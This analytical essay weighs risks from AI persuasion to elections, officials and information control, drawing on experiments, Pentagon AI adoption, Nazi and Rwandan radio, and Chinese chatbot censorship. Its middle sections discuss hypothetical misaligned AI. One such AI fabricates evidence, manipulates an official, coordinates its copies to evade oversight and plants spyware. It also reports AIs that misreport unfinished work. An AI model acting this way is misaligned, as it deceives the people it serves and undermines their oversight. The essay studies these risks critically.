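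Tadepalli also deliberately limits the essay to direct persuasion, in which an AI communicates information and opinions, and sets aside an AI that controls what a platform recommends. We can infer little about that kind of control from the failure of AI advertisements and fake accounts.

### From a swung election to catastrophe

Democracies often survive bad election results because the losers can usually try again. An election swung by AI persuasion would cause a lasting loss of self-government only if the winner wanted to stay in power regardless of the voters, gained enough control over courts, election officials and security forces to do so, and held on when opponents resisted. AI persuasion might help with some of this, for example by turning a narrow win into a majority large enough to change the constitution. But these steps depend mostly on laws, institutions and the loyalty of officials.

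What matters is how much AI adds to a danger that exists anyway:

added risk = chance that AI changes the winner × (risk under the new winner − risk under the old one)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI persuasion changes who wins an election, and that the new winner has a 3% chance of ending democracy while the old one had a 1% chance. The added risk is 5% of two percentage points, or one in a thousand. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the ability to swing elections could add a fairly small risk of catastrophe in any one election. Over fifty such elections around the world, the added risk would total about 5%.

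AI persuasion might also reduce the risk by sometimes helping to defeat the more dangerous candidate. If dangerous candidates and their opponents used it equally well, the effects would tend to cancel out. The argument for alarm therefore also has to assume that would-be autocrats will benefit more than their opponents. They might, if they have fewer scruples about deceiving voters or more help from people who own AI systems. The midterms don't support a general rule that the side spending more on AI wins.

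A ruler could also try to stay in power by using AI to influence voters heavily and win every election with an honest count. This would take a far larger advantage than those in the example. A government with an extra 0.8 points at each election would still lose whenever voters turned against it by more than that, as they eventually do with most governments.

A swung election could also matter by changing who regulates AI. A legislature that weakened safety rules at a critical time might make a later loss of control more likely, even if the country stayed democratic. Companies and investors already spend money to influence such elections. The Standard reports that Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores in a congressional primary. Bores, a New York legislator, had sponsored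 an AI safety law. Ordinary persuasion works best in primaries, so persuasive AI might make such spending more effective.

AI could also harm elections without persuading anyone. Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* argues that people may lose trust in elections if they believe politicians are using AI to rig them, even if this hardly ever happens. A candidate who lost narrowly could blame the other side's chatbots and refuse to accept the result. Nobody could quickly disprove the claim, because an effect of less than a point is so hard to measure. The article also points out that some elected leaders with authoritarian instincts already seem to act with impunity, which has nothing to do with persuasive AI.

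## Persuading officials instead of the public

A persuader has to change tens of thousands of votes to move a national election by one point, but a president, a general or the head of an AI company can make a dangerous decision alone or with a few colleagues. An AI that advises such people would avoid most of the limits on mass persuasion, because it would have few targets and they would have asked for its advice. It might also work with them every day for years, so it could try a second argument if the first one failed.

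Officials would also raise the relevant subject themselves, as participants probably seldom did in the eight-week experiment by Kalla and colleagues. A minister might ask an AI which weapons to buy, for example, and would have to stay persuaded only until they signed the contract.

Even a weak effect could be dangerous under these conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI advises 50 officials who each face one potentially disastrous decision a year, and that biased advice gives each a 1% chance of choosing wrongly. The chance that at least one official chooses wrongly that year is about 40%.

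Governments often guard against bad decisions by requiring several people to agree. If an AI has a one in ten chance of persuading each of three officials, and they decide independently, it will persuade all three only one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same AI and react alike, the chance could be close to one in ten. The number of officials who depend on a single system may matter more than how persuasive the system is.

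### The politician and the adviser

In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Cody Rushing (2026) describes how an AI might mislead an official. Rushing had run tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. During the exercise, players have to decide how persuasive AI is in a world where it does every remote job better than people and has sped up AI research a hundredfold. Rushing thinks most of them underestimate it.

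In the story, an AI sets out to convince a busy politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI says so directly, and other evidence arrives over a month. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. The AI fabricates a think tank report saying that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions have repeatedly turned out badly. The politician receives angry emails, some real and some synthetic, demanding action on an issue the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for arguments against the accusation, the AI gives the weakest ones it can find.

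The politician has good reason to listen to the AI. They once dismissed its warnings about an infrastructure bill, and their state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

Rushing claims only that such an AI could get most people to believe or do something "slightly crazy", a little outside what their colleagues would consider normal. It would not need to convince them that one plus one is three, and it could not. An official with an excellent AI adviser is in a different position from someone learning to resist a salesman, which is how people tend to picture AI persuasion. Believing the adviser is nearly always the right choice, so the official may never notice the one claim they should have questioned.

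### Whether officials use AI

Governments are often slow to adopt technology, which might keep AI away from the people it would need to influence. Rushing replies that adoption is already well under way. The main example is US defense secretary Pete Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. Others include legislative staff who use AI to summarise bills and an American general who described becoming close to a chatbot.

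The Pentagon's figures support this reply. Its AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and had over a million users two months later, according to the announcement reported in MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By July it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents, and the department planned to extend it to higher levels of classification (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September, a senior official said it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), about two thirds of the department's 3 million military and civilian workers.

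The rollout did lag behind the announcements. MeriTalk listed Grok as part of the platform in February, but BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* found no confirmation of this at around the same time. The Pentagon was not giving its whole workforce access to Grok and ChatGPT until September, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026), though eight months is still fast for a government department.

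These figures measure use of AI, but the argument depends on officials relying on it. BGR reports that early users praised GenAI.mil mainly for writing memos, making slides and drafting award nominations, while some officials doubted whether its answers were reliable. Most of the 2 million users also have no power to cause a catastrophe. It would be more useful to know how a few hundred senior people use AI, and whether they ever change an important decision because of it.

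However, senior officials can depend on AI without using it themselves, because their staff may use it to write what they read. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one such case. A legislator who avoids chatbots may still be reading what an AI selected as important in the defence budget.

A reader's comment under Rushing's post describes a case where relying on AI went wrong. Police in the English West Midlands banned Israeli fans from a football match, partly because an AI had made up an earlier visit to Britain by the fans' team. The error came to light only after the match, and the police chief apologised and later resigned. Nobody was trying to manipulate the police, who apparently accepted the claim because it looked like ordinary background information.

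Rushing's reply to this objection is the best supported of the three. Officials have adopted AI quickly, at least in the American military, and in at least one case an AI's false statement contributed to an official decision.

### Whether officials are too stubborn

People are hard to persuade of unwelcome claims, and politicians may be harder to persuade than most, since lobbyists try every day. Rushing answers that officials would have strong incentives to believe a capable AI. People trust sources that have helped them before, and they are influenced by colleagues, authorities and claims they hear often. They also prefer beliefs that suit their interests and self-image. An AI adviser could exploit nearly all of these tendencies, for example by presenting a request as good for a politician's re-election. Rushing thinks a determination to find the truth would be the hardest motive to exploit,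 but expects few officials to make the effort.

This reply fits Mercier's theory that people are careful about whom they trust. An adviser that has been right for two years passes any sensible check of its record, so a careful official would believe it. Jones and Bergen similarly think people who treat AI as an assistant or colleague might come to defer to it.

Rushing's example is a hard case for the AI, though. The politician has known the adviser for years, and the AI can't alter those memories. The politician may also trust an AI about bridges without trusting it about friends. Stubbornness probably offers much less protection on a technical question the politician has never thought about, because they have no existing view to weigh against the AI's advice.

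Rushing also points out that the AI has to succeed only occasionally, while people have to be constantly on guard. Suppose an AI gives a politician 1,000 pieces of advice a year, all honest except one, and the politician's staff check 50 of them at random. The staff have a 95% chance of missing the lie. If the AI told twenty lies, the chance of missing them all would be only about 36%. Staff can improve these odds by choosing what to check, starting with any claim that would lead to someone losing their job. But fact-checking won't catch a misleading selection of true statements, and Rushing suspects that much of the persuasion would work this way.

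Competition might discourage even these checks. In Rushing's view, people who distrust their AI will work more slowly and lose ground to those who don't. Officials already reason this way about developing the technology. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". But people who make bad decisions also lose ground, such as a politician who sacks a loyal and capable adviser because of a fabricated report.

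### Whether the truth would come out

The third objection is that someone would expose the lie. Rushing replies that people have often held on to false beliefs while others tried to correct them, citing tobacco executives who kept maintaining that smoking was safe. An AI that summarises documents and decides which messages to show could also block the correction or present it unfairly. Even if the victim of the lie complained in person, the politician would hear only one argument, having already accepted many on the other side.

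The tobacco example is weaker than it looks. The executives had a great deal of money at stake, and the public eventually learned that smoking kills. The example shows that the truth can come out too late to prevent an irreversible decision, but most of what governments do can be reversed.

Many people in government also have a reason to speak up. The accused adviser knows the accusation is false, can ask to see the evidence and probably has allies in the office. Opposition parties and journalists look for this kind of mistake. An AI that manages the politician's inbox cannot control phone calls or conversations in the corridor.

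In the story, these safeguards fail because the same AI has shaped almost every source, including the chief of staff, the think tank and the constituents, who seem to agree independently. Rushing accepts that this would be harder if copies of the AI had no shared memory, but thinks they could coordinate through shared documents. This assumes much more than persuasive skill, because the copies would have to pursue the same plan in several organisations for a month without anyone noticing.

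The Pentagon now uses several companies' models, which makes such a plan harder to carry out, but rival AIs can correct one another only if they are independent and can see the false claim. Rushing adds that the politician might not know what to do when two AIs disagree, and might trust neither, pick a favourite or dismiss the disagreement as a glitch. False claims will therefore sometimes go uncorrected, but Rushing gives little reason to expect this in a well-run office where people still talk to one another.

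### Human advisers are biased too

A commenter under Rushing's post makes the best case against it, arguing that human technical advisers are often "quite misaligned" too. They exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but this has not destroyed democracies. The commenter expects AI persuasion to cause roughly equally serious problems, unless the world becomes so confusing that leaders can no longer follow the issues even with advisers arguing on both sides.

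Rushing answers that human advisers have struggled to influence many decision-makers at once, and that leaders have still mostly decided for themselves whom to believe. An AI could be both adviser and executive assistant, and much of what the leader reads would pass through it.

The more convincing half of this answer is that one AI could influence many people at once. When a general exaggerates military threats and a finance minister exaggerates costs, their biases partly offset each other. If both take their briefings from the same AI, its bias could push them in the same direction. The claim that leaders will stop thinking for themselves is more speculative.

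The commenter also suspects that developers won't let AI systems speak freely on the biggest questions, such as whether AI is misaligned or conscious. Rushing agrees that developers will try to restrict such speech but doubts that they will fully succeed. Even a successful restriction would have a narrow effect, because an AI that can't discuss its own trustworthiness can still recommend cutting the budget of the people who test it.

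The commenter then asks what catastrophic belief an AI could persuade people to adopt that a human adviser would not have persuaded them to adopt anyway. Rushing has no particular belief in mind, but suggests that many individually harmless decisions might add up to a catastrophe, or that the AI might get someone to dismiss the few people who would have stopped it.

The argument has a gap. A single lie is hard to catch, but it can cause a catastrophe only if one false belief is enough to bring it about. Using a long series of lies avoids that requirement but gives people many more chances to notice.

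By the end of the exchange, the commenter accepts that officials would be strongly tempted to defer to AI as capable as the systems in the exercise, but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for this. If officials defer because the AI is usually right, testing it against debaters will not measure the danger, because an AI with no unusual skill in argument could pass and still mislead a government.

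### How much persuasion different requests need

People who disagree about superpersuasion often have different requests in mind. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, the economist Bryan Caplan said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he added. His interviewer agreed, despite being much more worried about AI.

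| What the AI asks of someone | Who might manage it today | Evidence that AI can |
|---|---|---|
| Accept advice on an unfamiliar policy | a competent adviser | strong for stated opinions, weak for official decisions |
| Turn against a longtime colleague | a trusted confidant with months to spare | none from the persuasion experiments |
| Devote their life to a new cause | a charismatic leader, with receptive followers | isolated cases |
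| Harm themselves after hearing ten words | nobody | none |

Caplan's remark concerns the bottom row, and Rushing's argument depends only on the first two rows. Elsewhere in the same interview, while discussing the news, Caplan describes how the slower kind of influence might work. He thinks it is very hard for a normal person to follow a biased source for a long time without absorbing the bias, even if they know about it, because correcting for it takes constant effort. He also borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Michael Huemer, in which a school teaches only true but damaging stories about one ethnic group and its pupils end up with a false picture of that group. An AI that chose what a politician reads could likewise use true stories to give the politician a false picture of an adviser.

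The third row is harder to reach, and exceptional human persuaders have usually needed favourable circumstances. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian royal family largely because the Tsarina believed he could help her sick son. Other people at court noticed his influence, and a group of noblemen murdered him.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the same forum, argues that an AI could still take over a country by helping ambitious people to power. Lenin and Hitler showed that determined individuals can seize a state. The essay argues that an AI could wait for a crisis, support many candidates at once and concentrate on those who made progress. This is its reply to the objections that societies adapt and push back, and that such successes may be down to luck. As evidence that some people will already act on a chatbot's behalf, it cites "AI psychosis", a popular term for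 cases in which people develop delusions during long conversations with chatbots.

History is a poor guide to a would-be dictator's odds, because we remember the few who succeeded. If the AI supported many candidates, one of them would be more likely to win, but each would be another person who could confess, boast or get caught. The essay accepts that the people in the cases of delusion are probably unusually vulnerable. Such people would not necessarily be useful conspirators.

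In the essay's other route, which requires less persuasion, an AI might win over the head of the company that made it. People who run AI companies generally expect AI to turn out well and are likely to think highly of something they helped create, so the AI would only have to strengthen their belief that it is trustworthy. If it succeeded, it could gain access to almost a billion users and hide spyware in the code the company's models write for other businesses.

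This is also the best available answer to the question of which false belief would be catastrophic. One commenter on the essay suggests that an AI that still needed people to run the economy would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up the building of robots and take over later. Many people already want to believe that alignment is solved, so the request is close to the top of the table. But AI companies employ researchers to test this belief, and they would have to be persuaded too, or overruled.

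### From paid strangers to officials

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't settle how well AI would persuade officials. The largest consequence for participants was giving away part of a £1 bonus, and none of them had to defend a decision to colleagues afterwards. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, nevertheless calls the results definitive and describes them as text-based persuasion with real-world consequences.

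Some of the differences suggest that officials would be harder to persuade. Officials know more about their own subject and are more likely to have firm views on it, as voters did on Trump and Harris, where AI moved them only slightly. Unlike the participants, officials also have staff who can look things up.

Other differences could make officials easier to persuade. Ministers often take charge of departments they know little about, and have to make dozens of decisions a week on unfamiliar subjects. They may have seen the AI give good advice hundreds of times. The AI would also have far longer than 14 minutes to persuade them.

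We can therefore infer little about decisions from a 13-point shift on an attitude scale. A shift of that size might change the decision of an official who was nearly undecided, but it would make no difference to one who was firmly opposed.

The experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions despite warnings is a closer match, because an official who drafts a report with AI is doing something similar. But the participants were only writing for a study, and a report to Congress normally goes through several people before anyone acts on it.

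### What depends on misalignment

Even perfect evidence that officials defer to AI would not show that the AI is trying to mislead them. Rushing assumes for the sake of argument that it is, and also takes the pessimistic view that developers will find it hard to make AI do what they want and that different AIs may collude. The fake think tank report and the weak counterarguments both depend on these assumptions, and how persuasive an AI is has no bearing on whether they are true.

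Caplan is optimistic mostly because he rejects them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he gave a less than 1% chance that machines with goals their makers could not edit would exist by 2060, because people don't want to build them. He isn't worried about being outnumbered by AI as long as people design it to serve human ends.

Developers don't always get the behavior they want, however. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that exaggerate how well they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished work that they plainly haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. These would be serious faults in an adviser, because a general who asks whether a plan is ready needs to hear about its problems. But evidence that AIs make their own work look good is only weak evidence that future AIs will spend a month turning a politician against a colleague.

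Some versions of the danger don't require misalignment. An AI that tried to help could still cause a disaster if it was wrong about something important and everyone deferred to it, much as the police did over the football match. Rushing also mentions that a foreign government might tamper with a model's training to give it a secret loyalty. Such an AI would be doing what someone intended, and the officials who relied on it couldn't detect the loyalty from its ordinary, excellent advice.

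## When a government or company controls what people see

The objections about attention and counter-persuasion apply mostly to open societies, where people can ignore a message or hear someone answer it. Both objections weaken when one government or company controls the channels people depend on, as a ruler would in the stable authoritarianism that Barnes feared in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Whoever controls those channels doesn't have to compete for people's attention and can block rivals' replies.

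### Two kinds of control

A government can block rival sources and make the remaining AI systems follow its line, and China does both. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and issued rules for generative AI that summer. AI services must uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Regulators also audit how models answer sensitive political questions. During an enforcement campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that two other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

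A company can decide what its own model will argue for, even though it usually can't ban its rivals. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give AI suppliers influence even if every campaign had equal access to the best systems. As an invented example, suppose campaigns A and B each reach 20% of voters using the same AI. It moves people ten points when it argues for A but only five when it argues for B, because its maker has trained it to argue less persuasively for B. Average opinion moves one point towards A. If the AI refuses to help B at all, and B falls back on methods that move people two points, average opinion moves 1.6 points towards A.

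Suppliers already make decisions of this kind, often for defensible reasons. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate just before the American midterms, and GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories in the experiment by Costello and colleagues. Three other companies' models did promote them in that experiment, which shows the limit of one supplier's leverage. Campaign B is stuck only if no other supplier offers a comparable model, or if all the suppliers refuse the same things.

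### German radio before and after 1933

Studies of radio give some idea of what a near-monopoly on a channel can achieve. Germany is a useful case because the political slant of its radio reversed. Until 1929, programmes were mainly cultural and educational. The democratic Weimar government then added pro-government political news and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. When Hitler became chancellor at the end of January 1933, the same stations began broadcasting Nazi propaganda.

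In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used the position and power of radio transmitters to calculate signal strength in each district. They compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with better and worse reception, adjusting for population, distance from large cities, earlier votes and other differences. As a check, they looked at the 1928 election, held before radio carried political news, and found that reception made no clear difference to the Nazi vote.

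Radio lowered the Nazis' vote share after the news became political, then raised it once they controlled broadcasting. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of 43.9%. These effects are several times larger than the 0.7 points by which an average American campaign advertisement moved voting intentions among people who watched it, even though the German figures include people who never heard a broadcast.

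The effects on listeners were larger still. The government's campaign in 1930 persuaded an estimated 37% or so of its audience not to vote for extremists, while the Nazi campaign in 1933 persuaded an estimated 10% or so of its audience to vote Nazi. Both figures assume four voters listened to each registered radio. The Nazis had only five weeks and mainly sought the votes of poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

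The Weimar government controlled the radio and kept the Nazis off it, but their share of the vote still rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, in the middle of an economic depression. People could still read Nazi newspapers, go to rallies and see that they had no work. A company that ran the most popular chatbot in a country with a free press would be in a similar position to the Weimar government, with strong influence over one channel and little over the rest.

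Radio also let broadcasters decide when to bring up politics, even though Germans mostly chose to listen for the sport, entertainment and culture. The chatbot in the eight-week experiment by Kalla and colleagues lacked this advantage, but someone who controlled a chatbot could do the same as the broadcasters, for example by opening each day with a news summary.

### When the audience already disagrees

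Adena and colleagues also studied radio's effects after the dictatorship was secure and elections no longer measured support. They counted the Jews deported from each city, most of them after ordinary Germans had denounced them, and the anti-Semitic letters readers sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. A radio signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 21% more deportations and 22% more letters.

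Radio's effect varied greatly between places. The researchers used records of pogroms during the Black Death, from 1348 to 1350, to identify cities with a long history of anti-Semitism. Radio had about three times its average effect in cities where a pogrom had taken place. In cities that had a Jewish community during the Black Death but no pogrom, a stronger signal was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. Medieval violence is an indirect measure of opinion in the 1930s, but the researchers found a similar pattern using votes for an extreme nationalist party in 1924.

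The backfire suggests that listeners were judging the message. If broadcasts had merely told people which acts the regime would tolerate, a stronger radio signal should not have reduced denunciations anywhere. So even a state that controls all broadcasting may put people off when it contradicts their firm beliefs. An AI might avoid some of this by tailoring its message to each listener, although using personal data has so far made AI only slightly more persuasive.

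### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In Rwanda, the broadcaster came closer to controlling all the news. Radio was most people's only news source in 1994, and the most popular station was RTLM, which Hutu extremists had founded. When they seized the government that April, they used the station to call for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. At least 500,000 Tutsis were killed within about a hundred days.

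Rwanda's hills block radio signals, so neighbouring villages can have very different reception for reasons that have nothing to do with politics. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used this to compare the number of people later prosecuted in villages with good and bad reception of the radio station RTLM. It estimates that RTLM caused about 10% of participation in the genocide, or 51,000 perpetrators. Reception of the other national station, which was much less extreme, had no clear effect.

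RTLM's share was much higher for organised militias, at 29%. Most of that came from villages near those with good reception, apparently because militia members who heard the broadcasts recruited others. An average effect per listener would not include these recruits. A propagandist may need to persuade only a few people who have followers and weapons.

The estimate has critics. *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, summarises a reanalysis in the journal *Civil Wars*. Its author objects that reception is a poor measure of listening, because Rwandans often gathered around a radio wherever the signal was good. The author also found that a village's reception hardly helped to predict how much violence took place there.

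The first objection makes the estimate less certain but doesn't necessarily mean it is too high. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, the comparison would tend to understate its effect. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because RTLM could have caused a tenth of the violence and still predict little about any one village when so much else varied. But both studies leave most of the violence to be explained by other causes.

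Education seems to have weakened RTLM's effect, which was about half as large in villages where primary education was one standard deviation more common. This may be because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. If so, counter-persuasion made a difference even in Rwanda.

### How states shape what chatbots say

Chinese chatbots clearly withhold information, but it is harder to prove that the rules are the cause. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36% and Ernie Bot 32%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

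The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so the Chinese models were not simply worse or more likely to refuse in general. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused only 10% of the time, although its academic origins might also explain this.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, changed one detail of a request at a time. They found that Chinese models refused more often when a political activity was set in China than when the same activity was set in a foreign or fictional country. The models also refused requests for help with organising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion, even when the people were going to demonstrate peacefully in favour of the government. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where harsh criticism can stay up but censors tend to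 remove calls to gather.

States also influence chatbots they don't regulate, because AI companies train models on web text and states publish a lot of it. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced this process in six studies. It found that about 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in one large open dataset, or 1.6%, matched material the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur, a language with relatively little text online.

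Waight and colleagues tested whether such material changes a model by giving Llama 2, an American model that anyone can download, extra training on it. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. Commercial chatbots' answers are consistent with this effect. When human judges compared answers to the same questions about Chinese leaders and institutions, they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable than the English one in 75% of cases. Across 37 countries, chatbots' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

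The comparison between countries can't establish the cause, because languages differ in many ways besides press freedom. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' views of political figures varied with both language and region of origin, which were hard to separate. The extra training provides better evidence because only the training material changed.

All of these studies measured chatbots' answers, not what users came to believe. Slanted answers probably have the most influence on people who are already working on a political question, as the users of the biased writing assistants were.

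### Entrenching the established view

The sceptics who expect established institutions to have the better AI think the more realistic danger is that AI propaganda will lock in what those institutions already say. Public worry tends to focus instead on fringe groups that spread lies.

Evidence on training data supports this view. A state that has run newspapers for decades has already put millions of articles where AI companies will find them. A fringe group could use AI to write 6,400 articles, enough to change Llama 2 in the experiment, but in ordinary training they would be mixed with everything else. The dataset Waight and colleagues examined has roughly 190 million documents in Chinese alone. Established views also start with a more receptive audience, and radio propaganda worked best on people already inclined to believe it.

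Entrenchment may be weaker in a democracy, because its established institutions include rival parties, newspapers and companies that have an incentive to expose one another. Hackenburg and colleagues also think that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. And AI does no harm by making an established view more popular if the view is true, as with the safety of common vaccines. Entrenchment becomes dangerous when an institution can protect its mistakes or its hold on power from challenge.

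A government that controls a medium can suddenly be replaced, as happened in Germany. The Weimar government used its control of radio to hold back an extremist movement, with some success. When the extremists took power, they gained control of the stations and only had to change the programmes. A democratic government that required AI systems to argue against extremism would likewise create a means of persuasion that its successors could use.

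### Persuasion, censorship and force

The Nazis seem to have taken power without the help of radio, although Hitler's propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, claimed in August 1933 that they could not have done so. They had no access to radio until Hitler was chancellor, and he became chancellor through a deal between politicians who thought they could restrain him.

The Nazis then took much of their power by force. Before the March 1933 election, the government suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders, while Nazis attacked their opponents' meetings. The party fell short of a majority even with the extra 2.9 percentage points from radio, and it needed other parties' votes to pass the law that let Hitler rule without parliament. By the summer it had outlawed every other party and closed the independent newspapers. By then, less effective propaganda probably would not have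 saved German democracy.

Censorship can also keep a ruler in power without changing anyone's mind. Protesting is safer in a crowd than alone, so people who dislike a government may stay at home if they can't tell how many others agree with them. A chatbot that refuses to help write a leaflet adds to this uncertainty even if it never argues for the government. Liu and colleagues found refusals of this kind, and their effect doesn't depend on how persuasive the AI is.

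Persuasion still helps a dictatorship, which needs many people to cooperate. German radio apparently led ordinary people to denounce their neighbours, and Adena and colleagues attribute 58% of new Nazi party members in the first two months of Nazi broadcasting to the broadcasts. Rwandan militias used the radio station RTLM to find recruits and sometimes victims. Even in these cases, persuasion is hard to separate from force. RTLM made clear that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and listeners believed this partly because it was true.

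AI persuasion would therefore probably make an existing dictatorship cheaper to run and harder to remove, rather than create one by itself. Persuasive effects fade, but this would hinder a state less than it hinders a campaign, because a state can repeat its message every day for years. A company without police or courts would have to rely much more on persuasion, and its users could leave more easily.

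### Ways around the controller

Someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics can switch to another chatbot. In an open society, this seriously limits any supplier's influence, provided that people notice the bias, which they may not. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, whereas only the user who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. A fact left out of an otherwise good answer is even harder to spot. Switching also won't avoid a slant that several companies' models have absorbed from the same state media.

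People in China have to bypass a block to use ChatGPT. Asking a domestic chatbot in English is easier but helps only a little. Pan and Xu found that the language of a question affected refusals much less than the model's country of origin did.

Users can also often get a model to reveal what its developer wanted it to withhold. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around. These workarounds help a determined dissident more than they threaten the government, which can tolerate a few people who use them. Earlier research on Chinese censorship, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that even a small extra effort stops many people from looking for information.

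The third way out is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its maker can't quietly change it later or see what people ask. But every copy comes with the restrictions its maker trained into it, and Liu and colleagues found extra caution about China even among open-weight models. Most users lack the skill to remove these restrictions. In an open society, a rival business can remove them and offer the edited model to everyone. In China, that business would have to submit its chatbot to the government's security assessment before the public could use it.
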